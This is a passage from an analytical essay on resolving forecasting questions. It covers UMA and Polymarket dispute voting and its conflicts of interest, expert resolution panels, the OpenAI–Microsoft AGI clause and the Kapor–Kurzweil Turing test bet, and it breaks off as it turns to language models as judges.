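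Voters also need a reason to check the evidence. The protocol divides a fixed reward for each market among voters in proportion to their stake. If the reward is $120, a voter with a tenth of the stake receives $12, while one with a thousandth receives 12 cents and would probably not bother to check.

Liu and colleagues estimated the necessary rewards by simulation. They used 3,029 Polymarket markets that people had challenged before June 2026, treated each market's open interest as the possible gain, and took the voters' stakes from UMA's records. They set α at 65%, UMA's voting threshold. Since nobody had recorded what checking an answer cost, they tried averages of 20 cents, $1 and $4 per voter. The first represents a check with AI assistance, and the others about five and twenty minutes of human work at $12 an hour. At these three costs, the required reward was no more than about $20,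 $120 and $480 for 99% of the markets that the protocol could admit.

These sums are small for markets that can hold millions, partly because the protocol can often get enough stake from one or a few large holders and so has fewer people to pay for checking. But a single mistaken or dishonest holder may then decide the market, which leaves more errors for the second tier to catch. The cost estimates leave out what voters could have earned on their locked stake, and some questions would take much longer than twenty minutes to check.

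The 99% also excludes 24 markets, less than 1% of the sample, that needed more stake than all of UMA's voters had. In these markets, an attacker could gain more from a false ruling than the stake needed to control the vote. The protocol would send such markets directly to the trusted authority, which would then decide some of the cases involving the most money.

All these calculations assume that each question has one correct answer that voters can discover. Augur had a market on which party would control the US House of Representatives after the 2018 midterm elections. Democrats won the election in November but didn't take control until January, so people who read the question literally could honestly disagree with people who followed its spirit. *Forking in effort-intensive Schelling game systems* suggests that a long enough dispute over that market might have split Augur between the two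 readings. Liu and colleagues exclude such questions from their guarantee, because confiscating a voter's stake makes no sense when neither answer is clearly false.

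## Optimistic oracles and token votes: UMA and Polymarket

Polymarket's international platform resolves questions about real-world events through UMA (Universal Market Access), an optimistic oracle that uses dispute bonds and sends repeatedly challenged answers to a vote of its token holders. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, reports that Polymarket adopted the system in 2022. Polymarket had a legal reason to let outsiders settle disputes, because this strengthened its argument that it was a decentralized offshore platform beyond the CFTC's jurisdiction. It has still kept considerable influence over the rulings.

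### From a proposal to a vote

Suppose the question is whether a company will release a certain AI model by 30 June, and it does so on 20 June. A proposer answers Yes and posts a bond, typically $750. Anyone has two hours to challenge the answer by posting the same amount. If nobody does, Yes stands, and the proposer gets the bond back plus a reward, which Polymarket Guide's *UMA Oracle* puts at $2.

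A proposer who can earn $2 or lose $750 has to be right more than 99.7% of the time to break even if every mistake is caught, which is a strong reason not to guess. But the bond is usually the same whether traders have $10,000 or $10 million at stake, so someone with a large bet can treat losing it as a small expense. Voters therefore have to provide nearly all of the stake needed to match what a manipulator could win.

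When someone first challenges a proposed answer, UMA opens a new request with its own proposal, bond and two-hour window. If nobody challenges the second answer, it stands. OpenZeppelin (2026), a security firm that audited UMA's new contracts for Polymarket, explains that token holders do eventually rule on the first proposal, but their ruling settles only that round. The market's outcome comes from the new request, so careless mistakes can be corrected without waiting for a vote. If someone had proposed Yes on 19 June, the day before the release, a challenge would have removed that answer and let someone propose a correct one.

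A second challenge sends the market to a vote of UMA token holders. People first have 24 to 48 hours to debate the outcome and post evidence in UMA's Discord channels, according to Polymarket's documentation. The vote then takes about 48 hours. A disputed market usually takes four to six days in all to resolve, and trading continues throughout.

Voters must stake tokens, and those on the losing side forfeit part of their stake to the winners. Polymarket said in a statement to Barron's that these penalties discourage voting "against a verifiable outcome" (Devor, 2026, *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*). But UMA has no later check on the vote, so the penalty falls on the minority even when the minority is right.

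UMA hides the votes until polling ends, which stops people from copying them directly, but voters can still follow the debate and guess which side will win. DL News' *Suspicious Polymarket activity triggers furore* describes a chat in which a token holder admitted voting for an answer they didn't personally believe. In 26 of 30 disputes before that article appeared in mid-2025, the winning answer got at least 95% of the vote. This could mean that voters were following one another, or that the facts were clear, as they usually are when someone has answered too early. Hart Lambur, UMA's co-founder, says voters know they are entering "a den of snakes" and that the rules encourage them to vote their own beliefs.

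### Who may propose an answer

Until 2025, anyone could propose an answer. In July of that year, *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025) proposed a version of the oracle that Polymarket could manage itself. UMA's token holders approved it on 6 August, according to The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*. Polymarket can now restrict a market to approved proposers and adjust its bond and challenge window, but anyone can still challenge an answer.

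The case for the change was that a small group already made most of the proposals and was right more often than other proposers. Polymarket Guide's *The Proposer Whitelist* reports that the first approved addresses had made 96% of proposals over the previous three months. They were right 99.7% of the time, compared with 85.8% for everyone else. At 85.8% accuracy, a proposer would lose about $105 per proposal on average if someone challenged every wrong answer, so the bond alone evidently hadn't kept careless proposers away.

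UMA started with 37 approved addresses and then relaxed the entry requirement to five proposals in six months with at least 95% accuracy, which means a newcomer with only five proposals must have gotten all of them right. By November 2025 the list had grown to 177 addresses. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month, compared with August. This compares only two months, with different questions in each, but a large improvement is plausible because the new rule excluded the least accurate group.

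Some experienced users objected that the restriction was too broad. Polymarket Guide's *Whitelist Address Standards* says that more than 80% of disputes are ruled "too early", mostly in markets on sports, weather and crypto prices, and argues for restricting only the kinds of market where disputes are frequent. But most Polymarket markets now accept proposals only from approved addresses, according to Polymarket Guide's *Whitelist*. That leaves newcomers few places to build the record they need. The restriction also does little about conflicts of interest, since a proposer with a perfect record can still have a large bet on the next question.

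### Clarifications from Polymarket

Polymarket writes the criteria and can add to them after trading has begun. It publishes these clarifications as "Additional context", which voters are supposed to consider. A clarification is not allowed to change the question's fundamental intent, but Polymarket decides whether one is needed and what it contains.

In March 2026 traders had about $12 million in contracts on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping that month. Two weeks into the Iran war, reporters asked Trump whether he had spoken to Xi about it, and he said he had. Chinese state media, which often report the two leaders' calls, never confirmed a conversation in March. On March 29 a voter with roughly 10% of the vote announced on Discord that they were voting Yes, and the price of Yes reached 96.5 cents without any fresh news.

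Polymarket then declared that there was no "consensus of credible reporting" that the two had spoken. Devor found that dozens of voters switched sides, and the market resolved No. Either answer was defensible, because the president's word was direct evidence but nobody had corroborated it. The switch shows that Polymarket's clarification largely determined the outcome, even though the token holders formally decided it. Voters lose money if they end up in the minority, so once Polymarket has stated its view, each has a reason to expect the others to follow it.

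Polymarket has also refunded traders in one case where it thought UMA's ruling was wrong. OpenZeppelin notes that Polymarket's new contracts let its administrator or arbitrator enter a result directly if a market gets stuck. Only a trusted resolver can finalize an answer under these contracts, and they set no limit on how long a market can stay unresolved, so traders depend on these operators even when nobody disputes the facts.

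### The Ukraine minerals deal

Polymarket ran a market on whether the United States and Ukraine would sign a minerals deal before the end of March 2025. They hadn't signed one, but UMA's voters ruled Yes. Jakobson, in *Polymarket’s $7M Ukraine Mineral Deal Debacle Traced to Oracle Whale*, puts the market at $7 million and traces the ruling to a large token holder.

A trader known as 50-Pence told DL News that he had proposed the Yes answer. He argued that the US Treasury secretary had said on television that there would be a deal the next day, and that the deal's later collapse didn't undo the announcement. This would be reasonable if the question had been about announcing a deal, but it was about signing one, and the promise of a deal the next day is evidence that none had been signed yet.

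An online investigator found that the wallet behind the proposal had bet $200,000 on Yes. The $750 bond would have been less than half a percent of that bet. Another trader says the wallet belongs to 50-Pence, who denies cheating. A person with direct knowledge of the matter told DL News that the proposer had chosen a weekend, when fewer people were watching. Someone challenged the answer anyway, and other users then allegedly flooded the evidence thread with posts urging voters to choose Yes.

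The proposal was premature, and voters could have ruled it "too early". They upheld it instead, which makes this the strongest candidate of the four disputes for a bought verdict. But the large holder's vote doesn't prove that someone bought the verdict, which would take evidence connecting the holder to a bet or a payment. Polymarket promised better systems and monitoring to prevent a repeat.

### Zelensky's suit

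A few months later, traders argued about whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had worn a suit before July. On 25 June 2025 he appeared in an outfit that the BBC and the *New York Post*, among others, called a suit. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that a proposer answered Yes on 1 July. After several challenges, UMA ultimately ruled No.

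The Yes side relied on the press coverage, since the market was supposed to resolve according to a consensus of credible reporting. The No side had a precedent from May, when UMA ruled that a similar outfit wasn't a suit. A menswear expert told *Wired* that the June outfit met the technical definition but that most people wouldn't think of it as a suit. Both answers were therefore defensible, and the criteria should have specified whether to go by press reports, a tailor's judgment or ordinary usage.

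The market's trading volume reached $242 million. Roughly $138 million of that, more than 57%, came in six days after the answer should have been settled. What Zelensky had worn could no longer change, so those trades were effectively bets on the ruling. The losing side accused large token holders of manipulating the vote and pointed out that all UMA tokens combined were worth only $95 million. But volume counts the same contract every time someone resells it, so it greatly overstates what a manipulator could have won. The Defiant found no proof of manipulation, and Lambur called the accusations meritless.

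A year later, an even larger dispute arose over a contract that required a "permanent" end to hostilities between the United States and Iran (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*). The two governments had announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, and traders disagreed about whether an interim agreement could count as permanent. Paying voters more or removing those with conflicts of interest wouldn't have clarified what the contract meant.

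### The UFO files

On December 10, 2025, UMA's voters ruled that the Trump administration had declassified UFO files that year. About $16 million had gone into the market, which went through two proposals and two challenges before the Yes ruling. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces major credibility crisis after whales forced a “YES” UFO vote* found no declassification order and no consensus of credible reporting that there had been one. The closest thing to a declassification was a set of images that the Pentagon had added to its website as part of its routine publications, and the Pentagon described the objects in them as unremarkable.

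The market was about an act of the administration, and an office had posted the government images in its normal course of business, though a defender of the ruling could argue that newly posted images counted as declassified files. If the evidence wasn't good enough for Yes on 10 December, the answer was "too early", because the administration still had three weeks to release something before the deadline. Traders also noticed that a similar market with a deadline a year later remained open. Any declassification before 2026 is also a declassification before 2027, so if the two markets used the same standard, they should have resolved Yes together.

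Critics suspected manipulation because traders bought Yes at 99 cents or more just before the ruling. One spent $615,000 at 99.8 cents about ten hours beforehand, standing to gain only about $1,230 on a Yes and lose the full amount on a No. The purchase suggests that the trader was very confident of the outcome, but someone who could control the vote would have made far more by buying when Yes was cheap. The ruling looks wrong on the evidence, but the late purchases do little to show that anyone paid for it.

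### Strategy's bitcoin sale

Strategy (formerly MicroStrategy), a company known for holding large amounts of bitcoin, sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May 2026 for about $2.5 million, an average of $77,135 each. Polymarket had a market on whether the company would sell any bitcoin by 31 May. The sale fell within the deadline, but Strategy disclosed it in a regulatory filing on 1 June.

The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) reports that traders challenged two successive proposals of No, which sent the market to a vote. The Yes side argued that the question was about when Strategy sold, and that Strategy had now confirmed the dates. Polymarket issued a clarification saying that nothing had confirmed a sale within the market's timeframe and that later confirmation "does not qualify". Yes traded at 12 cents while the vote was pending. DeFi Rate's *Polymarket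 Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market* reports that a Yes trader known as 0xDinosaur lost $500,000 and was pursuing the matter through legal channels.

Polymarket's position has a practical basis, because a market needs a date after which new evidence stops counting, or it might never close. But that date can be later than the deadline for the event. If the criteria had asked, for example, whether Strategy sold by 31 May according to information published by 15 June, the one-day delay in the filing wouldn't have mattered. Versions of the market with deadlines at the end of June and December resolved Yes without a dispute, but they don't support either side's argument, because the sale and the filing both came before those deadlines.

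The rule was ambiguous, and it was clarified in favor of the less natural reading after people had bet on the other one. Markets on AI releases can have the same problem. A company might give customers a new model on 31 May and announce it on 1 June. Or it might open the model to a few testers before the deadline and to everyone else afterwards, much as Polymarket did with its own US platform in the $59 million dispute that Bloomberg covered.

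### What reporters found in the voting records

In May 2026 three news organizations published analyses of who was casting the votes. The *Wall Street Journal*'s analysis, which Chepkova summarizes, linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. It also found that in about one in five disputes, at least one voter had a direct financial stake in the outcome. The second figure is lower because a voter with a Polymarket account may not have bet on the market in dispute.

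Barron's found conflicts much more often. Devor took a random sample of 50 markets that had gone to a UMA vote over a recent four-month period, and 36 (72%) included voters with live bets on the market. In all 36, the votes matched the bets.

The two analyses must have identified conflicts differently, because neither chance nor the different periods they cover can explain the gap between 72% and one in five. Allowing for the small sample, Devor's result is consistent with a true figure between about 58% and 83%. Market Briefs puts the past year's total at close to 2,000 disputed contracts, so one in five would be about 400. More than 1,150 markets went to a vote in the first four and a half months of 2026. If about 1,000 of those fell within Devor's four months, 72% would be 720, far more than the *Journal*'s total for the whole year. Devor counted any active bet, while the *Journal* may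 have ignored small positions or required firmer links between a voting wallet and a trading account. Either method could miss a voter who bet from a wallet with no visible connection to their tokens.

A match between votes and bets doesn't by itself show dishonesty. Someone who sincerely thinks that Trump and Xi didn't speak will bet No and vote No. Lambur told Barron's that the conflicted votes "didn't shift the overall vote outcome at all". If removing them would leave every ruling the same, then those voters didn't outvote everyone else, but they may still have influenced how others voted. A large holder who argues for one side on Discord can persuade smaller holders that this side will win, and the penalty for being in the minority gives them a reason to vote the same way.

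Nicole and Pogkas reported in Bloomberg's *Nine anonymous crypto whales gain control over Polymarket dispute outcomes worth billions* that nine wallets could sway the results. CryptoRank's *Nine Wallets Hold Decisive Power Over Polymarket Dispute Outcomes, Report Finds* gives their share as half the voting power. The *Journal* found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputes. UMA needs 65% agreement for a ruling, so nine wallets with half the votes couldn't impose an answer by themselves. If they acted together, they could block every other answer and would need only a modest number of allies to impose their own.

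Those votes also cost little compared with the size of the largest markets. The Defiant's 2025 figures imply that an average vote involved about 22 million tokens. If turnout has stayed near that level, half the vote was worth about $5.5 million at the 51-cent price Devor reported. Buying that many tokens quickly would push up the price, which gives some protection against an outsider but none against someone who already owns them.

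### How much of the market is in dispute

Polymarket's main defense is that disputes are rare. It told Barron's that only 0.21% of its markets had triggered a UMA vote in the past 12 months. With close to 2,000 disputed contracts, that percentage implies about 950,000 markets in a year, many of which must have been routine. For instance, Polymarket runs short-term markets on whether a cryptocurrency's price will rise, and an automatic price feed settles those without UMA. If the total includes them, the percentage is a poor measure of how often voters have to settle a question that takes judgment.

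Disputes involve a much larger share of the money. In April 2026, about 230 contracts with more than $1 billion in combined trading went to a ruling. *Strange Judges* (2026) puts Polymarket's first-quarter trading at $26.2 billion, or about $8.7 billion a month, so the disputed contracts equaled more than a tenth of an average month's trading. The comparison is rough because some of that $1 billion had built up over earlier months. A dispute also doesn't mean the ruling was wrong, and most of the "too early" rulings were probably right. Still, a trader with money in a large, vaguely worded market faces a much higher risk than 0.21%.

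### Reforms so far

The restriction on proposers is the main reform UMA and Polymarket have completed. It probably prevented many premature answers, but it wouldn't have changed the rulings on Zelensky's suit or Strategy's bitcoins, where people disagreed about the criteria. The number of contracts going to a vote has also kept growing, from 79 a month in late 2025 to 230 in April 2026. Shayne Coplan, Polymarket's founder, has called the process "messy" and indicated that improvements are coming. Risk Labs, the company behind UMA, promised changes to how token holders govern the system, but CryptoRank reports that it has paused them. In July 2026, Vigna reported in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's resolution process is open to manipulation.

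Polymarket's US platform doesn't use UMA. According to Polymarket Guide's *What is an Oracle?*, the company's Markets Team writes the rules there and decides whether an event has met them. This removes the anonymous voters but makes Polymarket the sole judge, as Kalshi is, so the people who wrote an ambiguous rule also decide what it meant. Another exchange, Hyperliquid, settles its contracts with automated news software, which some critics of UMA consider the solution. In the Strategy dispute, the software would still have needed the instruction that the voters lacked, on whether to use the date of the sale or the date of the filing.

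A more direct reform would bar people from voting on markets they have bet on. Anonymity makes such a ban even harder to enforce than one on question authors, since a voter can bet from a new wallet. Some voters also reject the principle. One is Scout, a prominent member whom the UMA voting group UMA.rocks removed over allegations of market manipulation. Scout admitted regularly voting on markets while holding positions in them, and told the *Journal* that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest".

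Scout has a point that the people who have followed an obscure question for months often have money on it. But they can present their evidence in the debate without having a vote. The person who weighs that evidence needs the time and expertise to understand the arguments, and Polymarket could pay for both.

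## Expert panels

Even a neutral judge with plenty of time would struggle with some questions about AI, because answering them takes technical knowledge as well as evidence. A platform can give such questions to an expert panel, a small group it picks for that knowledge. Olympiad coordinators do similar work when they mark proofs, but they normally have a marking scheme, which is seldom available for questions about AI.

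### Questions that no source can settle

Suppose a forecaster predicted in 2000 that by 2020 a program would be able to reach superhuman skill at the board game Othello purely by playing against itself. The design of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go that way, would very plausibly have worked for Othello. But if nobody built the Othello version, a strict resolver would have to rule No. The forecaster would have been right about the technology but lost points for misjudging what researchers would work on. The Atari test in Metaculus' question on weakly general AI has the same problem.

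The question could instead ask whether someone could have built the program with 2020's technology and a given budget. No website reports what people could have done, so experts have to judge. One version of the Othello question asks whether success would seem more than 95% certain. Experts who thought success was 90% likely would have to answer No, so forecasters would need to predict the experts' confidence as well as what was possible.

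Experts can also compare results from different tests. Researchers often switch benchmarks before any system reaches the score a question asks about. A game's publisher may also release a new version, and someone then has to decide whether a program that plays it well is better than OpenAI Five, which played the older Dota 2. Other questions depend on a disputed term. If a system has to learn without "hard-coded domain knowledge", for example, experts must decide how many hints its programmers may build in.

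Some questions, such as how promising a line of safety research will look in three years, will not be settled by any event. For these questions, the panel's opinion is the outcome, so the choice of members matters even more.

### The AI Forecasting Resolution Council

In 2019 a group of forecasters tried to create a standing council that any forecasting project could use for all these cases. *AI Forecasting Infrastructure*, by Terraform and Goldhaber, introduced it alongside a dictionary of AI terms and a database of 76 forecasting questions. A company called Parallel Forecast administered the council and chose among requests if there were too many.

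A project would send the AI Forecasting Resolution Council its question and the date by which it needed a verdict. On its request form, the council asked for the exact wording that members would rule on and told projects to show forecasters the same wording. Parallel might add a briefing to help members decide. Projects could also keep a request private, for use within their own organization.

The organizers wanted at least five members at first and possibly more than 20 later. Members needed a technical background in AI, at least at the level of a PhD student, and were supposed to come from a range of organizations and research fields. They would pledge publicly to answer to the best of their ability. The panel would meet about once a quarter and decide Yes/No questions by majority vote, without having to give reasons.

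The council launched as a trial with a public list of members, but it appears never to have published a verdict. *AI safety forecasting questions* (December 2023) outlined a new "resolution council" for questions that had no resolution source, which suggests that the original was no longer available.

The first members were to serve for about a year, but many questions about AI stay open for five or ten, and a forecaster who relies on a panel needs to know that it will still exist when the question comes due. The plan also required substantial work from volunteers for a symbolic fee. The organizers estimated that each batch of questions would take a member five to nine hours, so a panel of five meeting quarterly would work a total of 100 to 180 hours a year.

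### How much a majority helps

Suppose each judge has a probability c of ruling correctly, and the judges make their mistakes independently. A panel of three is right if all three are right, with probability c³, or if exactly two are, with probability 3c²(1 − c). The total is:

accuracy = c³ + 3c²(1 − c)

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time, because the chance that all three are right is 0.512 and the chance that exactly two are right is 0.384. With five judges, the majority is right about 94% of the time. But if the judges always make the same mistakes, a panel of any size is right 80% of the time.

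Members of a real panel probably make some of the same errors, because they read the same briefing, trained in the same field and may have talked to one another before voting. If five judges err independently on half the questions and together on the other half, the panel is right about 87% of the time, less often than a panel of three fully independent judges. An organizer would often improve a panel more by finding one judge who thinks differently than by adding two who think like the rest.

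A majority vote is less accurate than a single judge on questions that mislead most experts. If each judge has a 40% chance of being right, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of five 32%. This could happen if the criteria used a term in an unusual sense and most judges assumed the usual one.

### The AGI clause

The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft probably tied the largest stakes yet to an expert panel on AI. Some of its terms depended on whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 in exchange for access to OpenAI's technology, according to the Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit meant to build AGI for everyone's benefit, licensed only what it called "pre-AGI" technology.

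The 36-page contract stayed private until 2026, when it became an exhibit in the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, it defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". By 2023, OpenAI was saying that the six members of its nonprofit board would decide when it had built such a system (Fanatical Futurist, 2023). OpenAI would therefore rule on an event that ended Microsoft's rights.

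A later agreement, from 2023, reportedly gave Microsoft some protection. According to a summary of a report by The Information, quoted in Willison (2026), *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, AGI would exist under that agreement only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* pointed out that OpenAI didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029, so the threshold could be many years away.

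A profit test would still require a forecast, even though it sounds easier to check than a test of intelligence. The systems only had to be able to generate the money, so someone would have to estimate what they could earn. The test could also give the wrong answer for reasons unrelated to intelligence. A brilliant system might earn little if competitors sold similar ones cheaply, and a much less general system might make a fortune.

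In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft added a requirement that an "independent expert panel" verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft had worried about a premature declaration while OpenAI alone could decide. Microsoft was in a strong position to demand a check. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* explains that OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure, and could have lost as much as $10 billion if it hadn't become a for-profit company by the end of the year.

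#### What each company stood to gain

An early ruling would have helped OpenAI by ending its revenue-share payments to Microsoft. It would also have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods. Microsoft would have kept its rights to models and products through 2032, even after AGI, so it had much less to fear from the panel than it once had from OpenAI's board.

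Microsoft still had good reason to prefer a late ruling. The research rights would expire in 2030 even without one, but the announced terms ended the revenue share only when the panel verified AGI. If it never did, OpenAI could have gone on paying indefinitely.

Microsoft's interests were mixed, though, because it also owned about 27% of OpenAI. For every dollar of revenue share it lost, Microsoft would gain at most about 27 cents through its stake, leaving it at least 73 cents worse off. Until a declaration, the agreement also limited how much computing power Microsoft could use to build AGI with OpenAI's technology. A declaration would presumably have lifted that limit, which gave Microsoft one reason to want one sooner.

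The panel could act only after OpenAI had declared AGI, which made OpenAI the equivalent of an oracle's only approved proposer. The panel could reject a premature claim, but the published terms included no way for Microsoft to request a ruling if OpenAI made no declaration.

#### What the companies didn't publish

The companies never said who would sit on the panel or who would choose its members. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* also found no published criteria and no clear definition of what the experts were to verify. The announcement did not specify how many members the panel would have, how they would vote or how long they could take. Both chief executives had recently dismissed the concept the panel was supposed to rule on. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term", and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had described claiming an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark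 hacking".

Because the definition was missing, two equally competent panels could have used different ones and disagreed about the same model. The 2019 contract referred to most economically valuable work, whereas Fortune described OpenAI's public definition as covering most economically valuable cognitive tasks. If nursing, plumbing and farming count, the test is much harder for a system that works only through a computer. The contract also required AI to outperform people, while Fortune's version required only equal performance.

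#### Taking the question out of the contract

In a joint statement with Microsoft on 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been achieved were unchanged. On 27 April the companies removed the main reason for having that process. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft's license would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead. OpenAI had not announced a declaration of AGI in the six months since the companies agreed on a panel.

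A date and a cap were probably an improvement for a commercial contract, because they are much easier to check than AGI and they protected both companies. An early verdict could no longer stop OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, and OpenAI no longer faced an open-ended bill if the verdict never came.

Setting a fixed end date for payments was still a choice about what the contract should do. The clause originally kept AGI out of an ordinary commercial license, on the theory that such a powerful technology should serve everyone. Ending payments in 2030, whether or not AGI has arrived, doesn't serve that purpose. Question writers face the same trade-off when they replace "Will AI be able to do most office work?" with a score on a named test. The new question is easier to resolve but may matter less.

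The problem can recur in other contracts. The Daily Star reported that Amazon's 2026 investment in OpenAI could depend on either a stock-market listing or AGI. Anyone can verify a listing, but the AGI condition would need its own definition and judge.

### A bet with the procedure written out

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In that test, judges exchange text messages with a computer and with people and try to identify the computer. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) sets the stake at $20,000, which will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet.

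This is a tiny sum next to the OpenAI contract, but the bettors published far more about how they would reach a verdict. Under the rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002), each bettor or his representative sits on a committee of three. Those two choose a third member to represent a middle position, and the foundation chooses if they can't agree. If either bettor is unavailable, the foundation replaces him with someone who best represents his views.

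The committee picks three judges and three human contestants whom the judges don't know. Each judge interviews the computer and all three people for two hours apiece, making 24 hours of interviews in a trial. The computer then has to pass two tests:

- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- Each judge ranks the four contestants from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the people.

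The second test can overturn the first. Suppose two judges believe the computer is human but rank it 2, and the third ranks it 1, so its median rank is 2. If the three people's median ranks are 4, 3 and 1, the computer ranks above only one of them and fails.

Even these rules don't say how to combine the results of a session, which consists of at least three trials. If a computer has a 50% chance of passing each trial independently, it has an 87.5% chance of passing at least one of three, a 50% chance of passing at least two and a 12.5% chance of passing all three. The committee can settle this in its detailed procedures, and should do so before anyone knows how the computer performed.

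Some of the wording is also dated. Judges and contestants must be people whose intelligence has not been enhanced by a machine, including an external computer. Read strictly, that could exclude anyone who regularly relies on a chatbot. The bettors, or the committee if either bettor is unavailable, may change rules they find inconsistent, unfair, impractical or contrary to Turing's intent. They could use this power to fix the definition, but "unfair" is broad enough that the losing side could also use it to dispute the rules.

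The bet's detailed terms have already helped outsiders dismiss results that don't qualify. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman supposedly passed a Turing test in 2014, but *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) points out that it wasn't the test in the bet. Kurzweil also found the chatbot lacking and expected many more dubious claims. *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026) reported that two language models had convinced people they were human. That result is much stronger evidence of what AI can do, but Kurzweil wins only if a computer passes under the committee's procedure.

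### Choosing and replacing members

The committee's structure is common in arbitration, where each side names a member and the two agree on a third. If the bettors' representatives always vote for their own side, their votes cancel out and the third member decides. The committee would then be only as accurate as that member, which in the earlier example means 80% instead of 90%. The partisan members can still be useful, because each will point out evidence that the neutral member might miss.

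The choice of panelists matters most when experts disagree. Osher Lifelong Learning Institute's *The Case for Artificial General Intelligence* describes a talk by Eddy Keming Chen, a professor who argues that today's language models are AGI by reasonable standards, while acknowledging that many experts deny it. Whoever picks an AGI panel from people who have published their views can therefore determine the verdict. If 40% of a large pool would vote Yes, a panel of three drawn at random would have a Yes majority about 35% of the time, but a careful organizer could guarantee either answer.

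The Resolution Council's organizers suggested drawing voters at random from a larger membership. This makes it harder to stack a panel or bribe its members in advance, if someone neutral makes the draw after forecasting closes. But whoever chooses the pool still has influence, so the organizer should publish the names of the people in the pool and the qualifications they needed.

Recusal, or stepping aside because of a conflict of interest, protects a small panel more than a large one. Suppose the right answer is No and one of three judges will vote Yes regardless. The panel reaches No only if both other judges vote No, which happens 64% of the time if each is 80% accurate. On a panel of five, one such judge lowers the chance of a correct No from 94% to 82%.

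If a conflicted judge is removed from a panel of three and not replaced, the remaining two will disagree 32% of the time. The rules therefore need to name alternates in advance, or at least specify who breaks a tie. They also need to set a quorum, the minimum number of members who must vote. Otherwise an organizer could hold the vote when the likely dissenters are away.

Conflicts of interest will be common on AI panels. Many of the people best able to judge a frontier model work for its developer, own shares in the company or hope to get research access from it. They could still give evidence without voting, as bettors could in a token dispute. Members should also disclose any public predictions they have made if the ruling would confirm or refute them.

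Panels need to pay members for careful work without rewarding a particular answer. They can do this with a fixed fee that members receive even if they annul the question. The money should come from a fund that neither side can withdraw, so that panelists don't face the pressure an outside evaluator faces when paid by a developer. Under the Kapor–Kurzweil rules, whoever calls an early test session must raise the money for it, but the committee remains in charge of the procedure.

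The Resolution Council would have been better if it had published its reasons. Its verdicts were supposed to go into the dictionary of AI terms and guide later cases, but the next question writer can't learn which facts mattered from a Yes alone. Some members might speak less freely if an employer could see how they voted. A panel can avoid this by publishing one set of reasons for the majority and one for the dissenters, with the vote count but no names.

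### Forecasting the panel

The most common objection to panels is that forecasters end up predicting the judges' decisions. The Kurzweil bet is an example. The Manifold market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, which has traded at 60%, resolves Yes only if the Long Now Foundation announces that Kurzweil won. Barnett's (2020) Metaculus question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, has stood at 85%. Both forecasts depend partly on how the test is judged, as well as on whether a machine will be able to imitate a person.

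Commenters on *AGI When?*, another Manifold market, have discussed why the outcome of Kurzweil and Kapor's bet might not reflect whether an AI could pass the test. One argued that nobody will train an AI to lie as thoroughly as the test requires, so Kurzweil should lose under a strict reading of the rules. Another possibility is that Kapor will concede without any test because AI has become so obviously capable. Forecasters have to consider these possibilities as well as the progress of the technology.

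The earlier price formula shows how much a good panel helps. If an event has a 5% chance of happening and each judge is right 80% of the time, whether the true answer is Yes or No, a Yes contract should trade at about 23 cents with one judge. The price falls to 14 cents with three independent judges and 10 cents with five, which is still double the event's actual chance.

Forecasters can try to predict the judges without doing harm if the easiest way to do so is to predict the facts. That is more likely when the panel has a narrow question, a written standard and members without well-known opinions on the question. Choosing members at random also helps, because forecasters can't study judges whose names they don't yet know. Answers about the worth of a research programme will always depend partly on the judges, so the panel could rule on a few past programmes before forecasting opens and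 publish its reasons. This would show forecasters how the standard is applied. If two panels ruled separately on the same programmes, the organizers could also see whether they reached the same answers.

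## Language models as judges

In 2024, more than $6 million went into contracts on Venezuela's presidential election. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, but the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. It wasn't clear whether the contracts should be settled by official results or credible press reports. A platform can't convene a panel of experts every time this happens. A language model can read the criteria and the evidence in minutes, costs very little, and has no bet on the outcome.

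### Committing to a judge in advance

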